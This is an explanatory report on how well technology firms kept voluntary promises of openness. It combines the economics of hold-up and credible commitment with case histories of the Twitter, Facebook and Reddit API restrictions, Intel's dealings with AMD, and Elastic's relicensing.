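# How well technology firms have kept voluntary promises to share power and stay open

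## What is a voluntary pledge, and why is it hard to keep?

A voluntary pledge is a firm's public promise to limit its own future power or profit when no law requires it to. Technology firms have made many such pledges. Some have promised outside programmers free use of a platform, others have promised users a vote or an easy way to leave, and a few have promised to put a public purpose ahead of their investors. In 2014 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would not file patent suits against anyone who used its technology in good faith, and six months later Toyota opened nearly 5,700 fuel-cell patents. Firms tend to make these pledges early, when they have little to lose, and the pledges become hard to keep once a firm could earn more or keep more control by breaking them.

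Both car makers appear in a legal survey of promises not to enforce patents, Contreras, in *Patent Pledges*, which also gives a usable definition. The patent holder acts voluntarily, addresses the public or a large part of a market instead of a contracting partner, and receives no direct payment. Those features fit pledges about other things just as well. The edges are less tidy. When Ford publicly offered in 2015 to license some 1,650 patents on electrified vehicles, it made no commitment about the fees, and Contreras treats the offer as an ordinary invitation to come and negotiate. Ford had given nothing up. Voluntariness is also a matter of degree, since one common motive for a patent pledge is to calm the worries of government authorities. (Firms also pledge to win adopters for a technology they favor, to advance a goal they share with others, or to do some public good and collect the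 publicity.)

### Kinds of promise and kinds of outcome

A promise of access lets outsiders use a firm's platform, code or patents. Twitter made such a promise when it welcomed outside apps in its early years. Those apps worked through its API (application programming interface), which lets outside software use a platform's data and functions. A promise of control gives users, workers or other outsiders a say in decisions. A promise of exit lets people leave without losing what they have built up, through either data portability (taking their data to another service) or interoperability (communicating with users of other services without joining them). A mission promise ranks a stated public benefit above profit, as OpenAI's charter does. A promise of money, or benefit-sharing, gives part of a company's equity, profits or products to people who don't own the company. A single announcement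 can combine several of these promises, and they fail in different ways. A firm can end access overnight by changing its terms of service, but a promise to share profits can lapse without any decision because nobody sets up the scheme.

This report classifies pledges as kept, narrowed, withdrawn or never carried out. A firm has kept a pledge if it still does what it promised after doing so has become a disadvantage. It has narrowed the pledge if part survives under new exceptions, higher prices or a shorter term. It has withdrawn the pledge if it has stopped honoring it altogether, whether or not it announced the change. These labels describe what the firm did and don't assign blame. They also don't depend on whether the pledge is still published, because a promise can stay on a company's website for years after the company has stopped acting on it.

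Keeping a pledge means little until breaking it would gain the firm money or control. Evidence of that incentive has to come from something other than the firm breaking the pledge. Otherwise, every pledge counted as tested would be a broken one, and it would be impossible to learn from the record how often firms keep pledges under pressure. Such evidence could be that the firm has launched a product that competes with its partners' products, that a rival is making money from what the firm gives away, or that investors have offered capital on condition that the firm drop a restriction. A pledge that has not faced such pressure may still be sound, but it is untested.

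### Why a sincere promise can stop paying

Opening a platform costs its owner sales from the first day. *Innovation, Openness & Platform Control* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2013) models a platform worth V whose owner opens a fraction σ of that value to developers. The opened part, σV, works like a subsidy. Developers use it to build apps that attract users, and the owner forgoes the direct sales it could have made. A young platform with few apps has every reason to accept this loss. MySpace kept development in-house while Facebook let outsiders build, and one of MySpace's founders later said the company should have concentrated on five or ten features and left the rest to others.

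Outsiders lose bargaining power once they have built on a firm's platform. Economists call this danger hold-up, in which one party worsens the terms after its partner has made an investment that the partner cannot recover. DeLong (2008), in *Avoiding a Tech Train Wreck*, gives the old example of a farmer who invests in land near a railroad line and then sees the freight rates soar. The farmer is vulnerable because the investment loses most of its value in any other use. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, describes how such investments turn a contest among many bidders into a relation between two parties who are stuck with each other. A developer may have several platforms to choose from at first, but has little choice left after writing an app for one of them.

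For example, a developer might spend 100 to build an app that will earn 60 a year for two years. The platform gains 20 a year from the app. In the second year, the platform's owner can keep its promise of open access or change the terms and take 50 of the developer's earnings.

| | Promise kept | Promise broken in year two | App never built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | −100 + 60 + 60 = 20 | −100 + 60 + 10 = −30 | 0 |
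| Platform | 20 + 20 = 40 | 20 + 20 + 50 = 90 | 0 |
| Both together | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The developer whose terms have changed ends at −30 instead of +20, but still stays. It can't recover the 100, and in the second year it gets 10 if it stays and nothing if it leaves. The fact that partners stay on a platform is therefore poor evidence that the platform has treated them well. The breach also creates no new value, since it only moves 50 from the developer to the platform.

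The last column matters most to the platform because a developer who sees the breach coming does not build, and the platform then gets nothing instead of 40. Williamson lists three ways people avoid such a risk: they make general-purpose investments instead of specialized ones, bring the work inside a single firm, or do not trade. So the platform itself would like to make a promise that others believe. Breaking the promise yields 90 instead of 40, so the penalty must be at least 50 to deter a breach. If there is only a one-in-two chance that anyone imposes the penalty, it must be at least 100.

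Damage to a firm's reputation can be part of the penalty for breaking a pledge, at least for a time. Suppose a platform's owner can gain 50 from each existing app by squeezing its developer, but no new developer will then build for the platform, and each new app would have brought the owner 40. A young platform with 10 apps and 100 more on the way would gain 500 and lose 4,000. Some years later, with 1,000 apps and another 100 on the way, it would gain 50,000 and still lose 4,000. The figures are only a sketch, since real developers differ in how easily they are scared off, but they show how founders can promise openness sincerely and their successors can profit by ending it.

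Some firms may plan from the start to open a technology and later close it. *Exploiting Others’ Investments in Open Standards* describes an "open early, closed late" strategy, in which a technology's developer induces an industry to rely on it, then exploits that reliance to lock customers in and exclude rivals. Outsiders find it hard to tell such a plan from a response to changed circumstances, because the opening announcement and the later change of terms can be identical in both cases. Internal documents sometimes show whether the firm planned the change from the start.

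Lock-in may be less harmful than the example suggests. Farrell and Klemperer note in *Co-ordination and Lock-in* that firms compete in advance for the power lock-in will give them, through introductory offers and price wars, and that this can adequately replace ordinary competition. If the platform in the example had paid the developer 50 at the outset, the developer would still have ended up at +20 after the later taking. But this argument depends on the developer expecting the squeeze. A pledge of lasting openness weakens that expectation, and a developer who trusts the pledge has no reason to demand the 50 up front.

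Platform owners can suffer hold-up too. DeLong recalls that in the 1870s Illinois capped the rates of Chicago's grain elevators, which their owners could not easily move out of the state. An owner who fears that politicians will side with its customers once its capital is sunk may invest too little, or may voluntarily give up some freedom to head off a law. DeLong sees Microsoft's Windows Principles of 2006 partly as a concession of this kind. The principles reassured application developers that they could profit from their own inventions, though DeLong grants that Microsoft acted under pressure from the US Justice Department.

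### Remedies: a second supplier, or something to lose

Economists have long known two ways for a firm to make such a promise believable. One is to license a competitor. Chip makers did this so often that the practice has a name, second sourcing. The company that develops a chip licenses another company to make and sell it in return for a royalty. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, consider a monopolist whose customers must pay setup costs before they can use its product. Customers who foresee that it cannot guarantee low prices after they have paid are reluctant to buy. The monopolist can therefore raise its profit by committing itself to later competition if setup costs are large, though with small ones it can typically earn as much without the commitment. Shepard (1987), in *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, reaches a similar result for quality,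 using a model in which contracts can specify price but not quality. Rival licensees have to compete on quality, so buyers trust them to maintain it, and demand may grow enough to outweigh any added cost of splitting production.

The app developer would benefit in the same way. If the developer could move its app to a second platform and keep 45 in the second year after moving costs, the first platform could take no more than 15 before the developer left. The developer would end at +5. The second platform can limit what the first takes without winning any customers, but it must be available when the first changes its terms.

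Intel's dealings with Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) show how an expected second source, or alternative producer, can fail to appear. *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (Werdegar, 1994), a California Supreme Court opinion, recounts these events as an arbitrator found them. Intel wanted its 8086 processor to become the market standard and needed a second producer. AMD would have to abandon a partnership with another chip maker, Zilog, so it asked for a long-term arrangement, and the two companies signed a ten-year agreement in 1982. By mid-1984 Intel had decided to be the only source of its coming 386 chip. It hid the decision from AMD and from the market, where news of a single source might have cut demand. "We don't need a 386 2nd source," an Intel manager wrote in 1985, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one." Intel thus benefited from the market's belief that there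 would be a second supplier without having to license one.

The case concerned a negotiated contract, so AMD had a much stronger legal claim than the audience of a public pledge usually has. The arbitration still took four and a half years and 355 days of hearings. AMD won a royalty-free license to the Intel technology in its own version of the chip, plus more than $10 million for breaches over other products. The arbitrator refused the hundreds of millions AMD sought in lost profits, because AMD had waited too long to begin arbitration or to copy the chip by lawful reverse engineering. The contract had not required Intel to accept the AMD products that would have earned AMD the 386. Intel breached it by acting in bad faith, which is slow and expensive to prove.

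The other remedy is for the promiser to post something of value that it loses if it breaks the promise. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, called this a hostage, after the relatives whom rulers once exchanged to secure treaties. His later book, *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), sets out the model. A supplier spends k on special equipment before it knows whether the buyer will confirm an order, and a further v if it produces. The value of the goods to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to recover k from the orders that go through, so its break-even price p satisfies p = v + k/(1 − p). With k = 0.1 and v = 0.3, the price is 0.5. The buyer then cancels whenever the goods are worth less than 0.5 to it, even when they are worth more than the 0.3 it would cost to make them.

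Now the buyer posts a hostage worth k, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The price falls to v + k, or 0.4, and the buyer confirms every order worth more than 0.3. The supplier still breaks even, while the buyer's average gain rises from 0.125 to 0.145, so the party that makes the commitment is the one that profits. Williamson's ideal hostage equals the supplier's unrecoverable investment, because he wants the buyer to cancel exactly when production would be wasteful. The threshold of 50 in the app example is instead the amount needed to deter a breach that only moves money between the parties.

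Cash is a risky hostage because whoever holds it is tempted to keep it. A supplier might provoke a cancellation to seize the bond, or claim to have invested more than it did. A hostage also doesn't stop the parties from haggling over gaps in the contract. When a hostage serves only to show good faith, Williamson advises a king who cherishes two daughters equally to send the ugly one, because the other court will be less tempted to keep her. A more reliable arrangement is for both sides to make investments in the relationship that they would lose if it ended.

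Public pledges are also hard to enforce because they often have no specific recipient. In the model, a particular supplier holds the hostage and knows when to claim it. A promise to "developers" or to "humanity" has no such holder unless the firm appoints one. Without one, somebody has to notice the breach, prove it and have the standing to act on it. The Nobel lecture mentions softer supports such as reputation, disclosure, audits and private means of settling disputes, and DeLong recommends advance notice of changes and guarantees that no other customer will get better terms. These measures make a breach easier to see or make it harder for the firm to surprise its partners, but whether the firm loses its 50 depends on what those partners can do with the knowledge.

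### What the record can and cannot support

No one has a full list of technology firms' pledges. The closest is Contreras's database, which covers only patent pledges. When he wrote, it held more than 150 pledges made outside the bodies that set technical standards, and it was the only public resource of its kind. He names obscurity as one of the main weaknesses of patent pledges and proposes a public register. Historians studying pledges about votes, missions or shared profits have to rely largely on cases that reached the press or a court.

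Those cases probably overrepresent failures, because reporters are more likely to cover a company that shuts out its developers than one that leaves its API open for another year. If firms kept 80 pledges out of 100, and reporters covered every broken one but only a tenth of the kept ones, the public record would hold 20 failures and 8 successes, a failure rate of 71% instead of the true 20%. The record also misses some failures, especially promises that firms announced and then let lapse, because no single event marks their end. A count of famous cases therefore cannot show how likely a pledge is to last, though the cases are better evidence of how pledges fail. Comparisons between strong and weak pledges also need caution, because firms that accept strong restrictions may already have intended to keep their word.

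Some reversals have good reasons behind them. Parker and Van Alstyne, with the help of fourteen outside experts, judged whether the owners of 18 platforms had chosen the right degree of openness. They rated nine about right, six too closed and three too open, including the IBM PC, whose openness meant that IBM lost control of it. These are judgments in hindsight about what served the platform, and its partners might rate the same decisions differently. But in Parker and Van Alstyne's model, developers can also gain when an owner absorbs their inventions. Each developer would like to keep its own feature exclusive while building on everyone else's, but if all of them keep their features exclusive, the platform grows more slowly. The owner can solve this problem by adding successful features to the shared platform after a set period. If it does so too early, developers lose their profits and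 their reason to invent, and if it waits too long, it holds back everyone who could have built on the feature. In the model, the owner publishes the period in a contract before anyone invests, so developers can consider it when deciding whether to build.

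## What happened to open platforms once openness became expensive?

Twitter, Facebook and Reddit grew with the help of outside programmers, to whom they gave free access, and later shut many of them out. Unlike the platform owner in Parker and Van Alstyne's model, none of them had published a date or condition for the change in advance. Some of the reasons they gave were good, but the closures also hit people who had never competed with the platforms, especially academic researchers.

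### Twitter

Twitter released its first API in September 2006, a few months after launching the service. Van der Mersch (2016), in *Twitter’s 10 Year Struggle with Developer Relations*, describes the release as mostly a reaction to programmers who were already copying data from the website. Anyone with a Twitter account could use the API without further limits. Outsiders soon built the first full search engine for tweets and the first iPhone app. In a 2007 interview, excerpted in AVC's *Biz Stone on Read/Write Talk*, co-founder Biz Stone called the API arguably the most important thing Twitter had done. He said it carried ten times the website's traffic and that the company wanted to keep working on it.

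Up to this point, Twitter had invited outside developers in, which hardly amounted to a pledge. Its incentives changed in 2010, when it bought Tweetie, an iPhone app made by outsiders, and made it the official app. Twitter now competed with its partners but still depended on them. The Los Angeles Times' *Twitter founders announce developments, reassure developers at San Francisco conference* (2010) reported that 75% of Twitter's traffic came from outside its own site.

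Twitter made its explicit promise in March 2011, in the same message as its first serious restriction. Sarver (2011), in *consistency and ecosystem opportunities*, told developers to stop building new clients, meaning apps that reproduced the mainstream experience of reading and posting tweets. He said that the different ways clients displayed tweets confused users, and that some clients had broken Twitter's privacy rules. Existing clients could continue under close supervision. He also promised developers that Twitter would always be a place where a smart programmer could build a great company.

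Replies on the mailing list began within half an hour. One developer had spent five months on an iPad app that was almost ready for release and could not tell whether Twitter now forbade it. Another questioned Sarver's figure that 90% of active users used official apps each month, since it would include someone who opened the official app once and used a rival's app every day. A third compared the old and new terms of service and found that Twitter, which had wanted partners to build valuable "businesses" around its data, had changed the word to "tools" that day. Ed Borasky made the most useful point, that nearly all the companies Sarver listed as thriving also worked with Facebook, LinkedIn or other networks. This gave them alternatives to Twitter, which are the best protection a developer can have against hold-up.

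That August, Twitter (2012) added user limits to the policy. A new client would need permission to exceed 100,000 users, and a client already above that limit could double its current number but then add no more. The company published a grid that sorted apps by whether they served businesses or consumers and whether they analyzed tweets or let people interact with them. It wanted to limit only some of the consumer apps for interacting with tweets. After complaints, it stressed that the cap covered a small set of clients that copied its core experience, The Next Web reported in *Twitter releases API V1.1* (2012). By then the founders' account of the past had also changed. Evan Williams, who had started the company with Stone, called it an overblown myth that Twitter owed nearly all its growth to outsiders.

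DataSift sold analysis of Twitter data to businesses, which the grid placed among the areas Twitter wanted to encourage. Twitter then bought Gnip, a competing reseller, and in 2015 ended DataSift's access to data for resale. Stratechery, a newsletter on technology strategy, called this a complete reversal of a position that had drawn investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Twitter had similarly stopped welcoming third-party clients when it acquired one. Following the company's guidance did not protect developers, because Twitter could later decide to sell the same kind of product itself.

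In October 2015 Jack Dorsey, newly confirmed as Twitter's chief executive, apologized at a developer conference. He said the company's dealings with outside programmers had grown confusing and hard to predict, and that he wanted to "reset" the relationship, according to TechCentral.ie's *Twitter tries to woo back frustrated developers* (2015). Twitter was struggling to attract new users, and analysts and investors partly blamed its treatment of developers, according to Vanian (2015), in *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey to developers*. The apology gave developers no new rights. A month later Twitter removed a free feature that counted how often people had shared a web page, and anyone who wanted equally precise counts had to buy them from Gnip.

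Twitter made a more serious attempt to reopen its platform in 2021. It deleted the policy passage that discouraged copies of its core service, released a new API, and bought a startup whose founder, Amir Shevat, took charge of the reopening. In *Developer platforms are all about trust, and Twitter lost it*, Shevat (2022) recalls warning Dorsey that Twitter would get only one chance to repair its relationship with developers. When a developer asked what guaranteed the new policy would last, Shevat pointed to the team Twitter had assembled and promised to say so if anything changed. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and on November 4 the company fired Shevat and most of the team of more than 100.

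Third-party Twitter clients stopped working on January 12, 2023. Five days later Twitter announced that it was enforcing "long-standing" rules, without naming one, and two days after that it changed its developer agreement to ban substitutes for its own apps. According to Engadget's *Twitter’s new developer terms ban third-party clients* (2023), the history contradicted the company's explanation. Twitterrific, a 16-year-old client credited with coining the word "tweet", closed. The developer of Fenix, another client, had withdrawn his Android version, but the iPhone version still worked, people were still buying it, and nobody at Twitter had told him whether to stop selling it.

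On February 2, 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API. Its most expensive published plan had cost $2,899 a month, according to Social Media Today (2023). The new plans for large users started at $42,000 a month.

| Period | Plan | Price | Posts per month | Price per 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | Free academic access | $0 | About 100 million | $0 |
| 2023 | Basic | $100 a month | 10,000 | $10.00 |
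| 2023 | Smallest enterprise plan | $42,000 a month | 50 million | $0.84 |
| 2023 | Largest enterprise plan | $210,000 a month | 200 million | $1.05 |
| 2026 | Pay per use | $0.005 a post | Up to 3 million | $5.00 |

X, as Musk renamed Twitter in 2023, changed its prices again in February 2026, when it began charging by use and kept free access only for what it calls "for-good public utility apps" (Roboin, *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued*, 2026). By late April, pay-per-use pricing had replaced the flat plans, which then cost $200 and $5,000 a month (Duong, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, 2026). At X's listed rates, a hobbyist who reads 10,000 posts a month pays $50, half the 2023 price. A researcher who reads the monthly maximum of three million posts pays $15,000 for about 3% of what Twitter once gave academics for free.

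Twitter narrowed its offer to developers in 2011 and 2012, partly restored it in 2021, and withdrew it from makers of client apps in 2023. It had promised that a developer could always build a great company on its platform, but it never wrote into its terms what would happen if it changed its mind.

### Facebook

Facebook made the clearer promise on May 24, 2007, when Mark Zuckerberg told more than 750 developers and partners that social networks had so far been closed platforms. "Today, we're going to end that," he said (Facebook, 2007). Any developer in the world could now build on Facebook's "social graph", its name for the connections between users. More than 65 partners had over 85 applications ready that day, according to a second release from Facebook (2007). Zynga and other game makers soon built large businesses on games that spread from friend to friend through messages. Users complained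 about the messages, and Facebook curbed them.

Facebook restricted rivals' access to its platform. On January 24, 2013, Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos that let new users look up their Facebook friends. Facebook blocked the lookup the same day, after an executive proposed the block by email and Zuckerberg answered, "Yup, go for it."

The exchange became public almost six years later, in December 2018, when Damian Collins, who chaired a committee of the UK Parliament, published 250 pages of internal Facebook papers. He had obtained them from Six4Three, an app developer that was suing the company. Facebook replied that the emails were out of context, as bit-tech's *Collins publishes Facebook document trove* (2018) reported. That is a fair warning, since the collection began as evidence for one side in a lawsuit, but it does little to change the meaning of the Vine exchange,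 because the proposal named the new product and the answer approved the block. Facebook also defended its old rule against apps that copied its core functions, saying such rules were common in the industry, but it dropped the rule that same month.

The larger closure affected data about friends. Facebook users could originally give an app information about friends who had never heard of it. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this, and gave existing apps a year to adapt. Users had been able to vote on some Facebook policies until 2012, but they got no vote on this one. Apps that depended on friends' data could no longer work as designed. One of them was Six4Three's app, a poor example of the benefits of openness because it searched friends' photos for pictures of people in swimwear.

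Collins concluded from the papers that Facebook had let selected companies, including Netflix and Airbnb, keep fuller access after the deadline. Facebook replied that any extensions were short and meant to keep apps from breaking, and that in some cases developers saw only lists of friends. The papers also show that in 2012 Zuckerberg considered charging developers for access. He came to favor reciprocity, which meant requiring apps to let people share their activity in the app back to Facebook. Privacy and commercial advantage were both factors, but the documents don't show how much each one counted.

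In December 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a competition case against Facebook. It argued that the company had illegally kept a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp and by using its API rules to deny access to apps that might become rivals. Judge James Boasberg rejected the API part in June 2021. He held that a general policy of refusing to deal with competitors was lawful because even a monopolist usually has no duty to help them. Cutting off individual apps might have been unlawful, he said, but those cut-offs dated from 2013, and the FTC was seeking an order available only for current or imminent violations. In January 2022, he let a revised complaint about the acquisitions proceed but again excluded the API rules, because Facebook had dropped them in 2018.

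Judge Boasberg ruled for Meta, formerly Facebook, on November 18, 2025. He found that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta still held a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube, so the ruling does not establish that Facebook treated developers fairly. It still leaves developers little hope of help from competition law, because the authorities sued seven years after the harm to Vine and similar apps.

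### Reddit

Reddit, a network of discussion forums run by volunteer moderators, kept its API free for longer than Twitter did. Christian Selig, whose iPhone app Apollo was a popular alternative to the official one, said that Reddit told him in January 2023 to expect no changes that year. In April Reddit announced that it would start charging. On May 31 Selig learned that the price would be $12,000 for every 50 million requests, starting in July.

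Apollo had made 7 billion requests in the previous month. At $12,000 per 50 million requests, that volume would have cost $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year. Selig had sold yearly subscriptions at prices that assumed free access, and he had 30 days to find the money or rebuild the business. He closed the app on June 30 and estimated that refunds could cost him around $250,000.

From June 12, moderators made more than 8,500 forums private to protest Reddit's new API prices. Reddit relied on their unpaid work, but it controlled the forums and told moderators who stayed closed that it could replace them. Most of the forums reopened. Reddit kept the prices, with exemptions for noncommercial accessibility apps and for tools that moderators used. The company had once promised its users shares, but neither users nor moderators had any formal power over a decision like this one.

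Reddit narrowed its pledge, to the extent that it made one, to low-volume use. A small project can still make 100 free requests a minute. The assurance to Selig lasted about three months. According to Selig, Reddit gave it only in a phone call.

### How good were the reasons?

Privacy is the strongest defense for restricting access to a platform, at least in Facebook's case. A personality quiz collected data that ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. About 270,000 people installed the quiz, and through their friends it reached up to 87 million profiles, or more than 300 for each person who had consented. No promise to developers could justify letting apps continue to collect data from users' friends. Facebook announced in 2014 that it would end this access, before the press reported on the firm's use of the data, so the scandal can't have been the motive, though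 it does show that the decision was right.

The further restrictions of 2018 are harder to judge. In *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, published in Internet Policy Review, a group of leading internet researchers argued that the restrictions served Facebook's control of data as much as its users' privacy. They wanted a separate API for research, open to any scholar whose project had passed ethical review. That would have dealt with most of the privacy problem without shutting researchers out. But the quiz's creator was an academic at a well-known university, so Facebook had some reason to be wary of scholars.

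Burnat and Davidson (2025), in *The Accountability Paradox*, call the privacy argument more of a "rhetorical shield" than a real motive. Their best evidence is that Twitter, Reddit, TikTok and Meta all gave commercial partners more data than they gave researchers. This is suggestive, but a company might sincerely think such a sale less risky than an open API, because a paying partner signs a contract and can lose its access for misuse. They also report, without giving percentages, that platforms often cited privacy but seldom explained how the new rules protected it. Their argument is strongest for data that anyone could already read on the web.

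Musk gave a different reason in 2023. He said that bot operators and "opinion manipulators" were abusing free access, and that a fee of about $100 with an identity check would stop them. This might justify the $100 fee, but it doesn't explain the $42,000 minimum for larger users or the ban on clients, which ordinary account holders used. After criticism, Twitter offered a free plan that let apps post but do nothing else. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) called this useless for research. The plan was also inconsistent with Musk's concern about bots, because posting is the part of the API that spammers need most.

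Money was a real problem at Twitter. Musk said it was losing $4 million a day when he took over, and data sales already brought in more than $500 million a year. When Twitter imposed its earlier restrictions, it needed advertising revenue before its 2013 stock market listing, and its systems kept failing under heavy traffic. Clients that showed tweets without advertisements used its servers and earned it nothing. But Twitter could have chosen milder remedies, such as requiring clients to carry its advertisements or pay it a share of their subscriptions. The same agreement could have covered its complaints about inconsistent display and privacy violations.

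Reddit seems to have set its price well above cost. An average Apollo user made 344 requests a day, which would have cost Selig about $2.50 a month. He estimated that this was about 20 times what Reddit earned from a typical user. He was paying the image host Imgur $166 for 50 million requests. Reddit replied that Apollo was inefficient and that a well-run app would pay less than $1 per user each month. Even if that is true, Selig could not have rewritten the app and moved his subscribers to a new price in 30 days. A firm that wanted to recover its costs and keep the apps would probably have given him more time.

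Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, also objected to giving valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free. AI developers had trained their models on Reddit conversations without paying. His complaint was reasonable, and it supports charging for bulk copying. But Apollo fetched posts so that people could read and reply to them, and their replies added to the conversations Reddit wanted to sell. Reddit could have set one price for reading apps and another for AI companies. It later licensed its data to Google and OpenAI. X now gives its larger API customers credits worth up to 20% of what they spend, which they can use at xAI, Musk's AI company.

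API Evangelist, a blog about the business of APIs, argued in July 2023 that all this followed a standard script for venture-backed startups: open the API to attract a community, then restrict it and charge for access. Twitter and Reddit both fit that sequence, but it is weaker evidence that they planned it. Twitter spent money on reopening its API in 2021, which makes little sense if it had always meant to close it. The demand for AI training data that made Reddit's archive valuable hardly existed when Reddit opened its API. Developers would have lost just as much whether or not the companies had planned the restrictions.

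### What researchers lost

Academics had come to depend on Twitter because it was more open than its competitors. Bastos (2025) notes in *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* that Facebook reserved its feed of public posts for a limited set of media publishers, while anyone could collect a free, real-time 1% sample of public tweets. From 2021, approved academics could also search the full archive. For a short time during the pandemic, some had access to a live record of deletions and suspensions, which showed that more than 15% of tweets later disappeared. Stokel-Walker (2023) reports in *Twitter’s $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* that scholars published over 17,500 papers based on Twitter data between 2020 and early 2023.

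The archive access lasted two years. When Twitter announced the new prices, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed its field and counted more than 250 projects in danger and at least 76 long-term efforts, such as public dashboards and software, that would have to end. According to its open letter, which Nieman Lab reprinted, researchers had been able to buy a 10% sample of all tweets, about a billion a month, at low cost. The most expensive new plan offered a fifth as many for roughly 400 times the price. The researchers made these estimates while campaigning against the change, but Botometer, a widely used tool for detecting bots, did shut down, and so did Pushshift, the main archive of Reddit posts for research.

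Burnat and Davidson tried to assess the damage more systematically. Their audit of X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta covered January 2018 to December 2024 and drew on API documentation, developer policies and researchers' experiences. For each company, they asked how much data researchers could get compared with before, what researchers had to do to get it, how their access compared with that of commercial partners, and whether it met the requirements of the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society.

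X had gone from one of the most open platforms to one of the most closed. Reddit opened a program for researchers in late 2023, but it approved only about 34% of applications, limited the data to the past six months and required that its staff review papers before publication. Meta charged nothing and had the most formal process. In August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow how posts spread. None of the four platforms let researchers measure how its algorithms amplified posts or see what its moderators had removed. Burnat and Davidson call the result an "accountability paradox" because the platforms were handing AI systems more of the decisions about what to amplify or remove, while outsiders could check fewer of them.

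The audit is more useful as a description than as a measurement. The ratings are the two researchers' judgments, and they call their assessment of the law preliminary. They give two different annual prices for Reddit, $12,000 and more than $20,000. They cite a 13% fall in Twitter-based studies in 2023, but also say that no peer-reviewed source has quantified the yearly change. Reddit's legal ratings need particular caution because the EU had not designated it as a very large platform during those years, so the duty to share data didn't apply to it. The verdict on X has outside support. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

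### How Intel reassured its partners

Intel faced the same suspicion as the three platforms and handled it better. Processors are worth little without software, peripherals and other complements, and Intel could not make all of these itself. The firms that might make them had good reason to fear that Intel would enter their markets once they succeeded. In *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (2007), Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson studied how Intel dealt with this fear, drawing largely on interviews with its managers.

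Intel made chipsets and motherboards itself, which it had not promised to avoid, partly because new processors would not sell until someone made boards for them. But it divided the work inside the company. The Intel Architecture Lab developed shared technical interfaces and helped outside firms use them, and Intel didn't expect the lab to earn its own profit. Other divisions sold complementary products and had to make money on them. An outside firm could therefore talk to people whose job was to increase demand for processors and who gained nothing by taking its business. Intel also gave away intellectual property in interfaces such as USB, the standard for connecting devices to a computer.

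Gawer and Henderson treat this structure as a form of commitment, though a soft one, since Intel's management could have reorganized the company at any time, much as Musk dismissed Shevat's team. Intel's word was not reliable in general, since it had let AMD go on believing that AMD would be a second source for the 386. Its partners could trust it more on complements because each good product that someone else made for the PC helped Intel sell another processor. A client like Tweetbot also brought users to Twitter, but it replaced the screen where Twitter meant to show them advertisements, and no internal structure would have removed that conflict.

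The interfaces also gave Intel's partners more lasting access. A manufacturer with the USB specification and a royalty-free license could keep making devices whatever Intel decided next, whereas Apollo and Twitterrific depended on another company's servers every time a user opened them.

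## Have promises about open-source code and patents lasted longer?

Open-source promises have lasted longer than promises of platform access, but only for code that a company has already released. Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis all put new restrictions on their software between 2021 and 2024. Users kept the versions they already had, and other companies used those versions to start forks (independent continuations of a program). But the three companies did not keep their assurances about future versions. Patent pledges are harder to judge, since some have survived only because nobody wanted the patents.

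### Why a company cannot take back released code

Anyone may use, change and pass on open-source code, including for profit. Its authors keep the copyright and grant these rights through a license that comes with every copy. The Apache 2.0 license, which Elastic used, grants them perpetually and irrevocably to anyone who follows its terms. The BSD license, which Redis used, doesn't contain the word "irrevocable", so a copyright owner could argue that the permission can be withdrawn. Redis never tried this, and an owner who did would have to make that argument against everyone who had built on the code.

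A license covers only the code it comes with. A company that holds the necessary rights can release later versions under a different license, which programmers call relicensing. Elastic published version 7.10 of its software under an open license and version 7.11 under one that shuts out competitors.

Outside contributors can block a company from changing a project's license, because they own the copyright in the code they wrote. Their power depends on the existing license. Under a copyleft license such as the GPL, anyone who distributes a changed version must keep it under the same license, so a company that wants different terms needs permission from every contributor whose code it keeps. The Linux kernel has thousands of contributors, and no company could realistically get permission from all of them. Contributors have much less power under a permissive license such as Apache or BSD, which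 lets anyone add restrictions to a version that includes other people's work, provided the original notices stay in place.

Many companies also ask contributors to sign a contributor license agreement (CLA), which lets the company release their work on other terms. In *Elasticsearch does not belong to Elastic*, the programmer DeVault (2021) concluded from Elastic's license change that nobody should ever sign one. The advice is sound for copyleft code but would not have kept Elasticsearch or Redis open source. An old Redis license page credits most of the code to two programmers, Salvatore Sanfilippo and Pieter Noordhuis, but the company didn't need their consent because the BSD license already allowed it to build a restricted product from their work.

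### Elastic

Elasticsearch is a program for searching large collections of text and data. Elastic gave it away and sold extra features. In February 2018 the company announced that it would also publish the code for those features, alongside the open code but under its own license, which limited what others could do with it. Shay Banon, who created Elasticsearch, assured users that the open part would keep its license. "We will remain an open source company," he wrote in Elastic's *Doubling Down on Open*. In April Elastic added that it would never change the license of its Apache-licensed code. AWS's *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* (2021) later quoted that promise against the company.

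AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had sold Elasticsearch as a hosted service since 2015, so Elastic knew who else would profit from the code when it made its promise. It kept the promise for almost three years. In January 2021, Banon announced in *Doubling down on open, Part II* that new versions would come only under Elastic's own license or the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Under the SSPL, a company that sells the program as a service must publish the source code of the systems it uses to manage that service. Banon blamed cloud providers that sold open-source products without contributing to them. He also said that one reason for the 2018 arrangement, which he had not mentioned at the time, was to keep Elastic's free features out of Amazon's hands.

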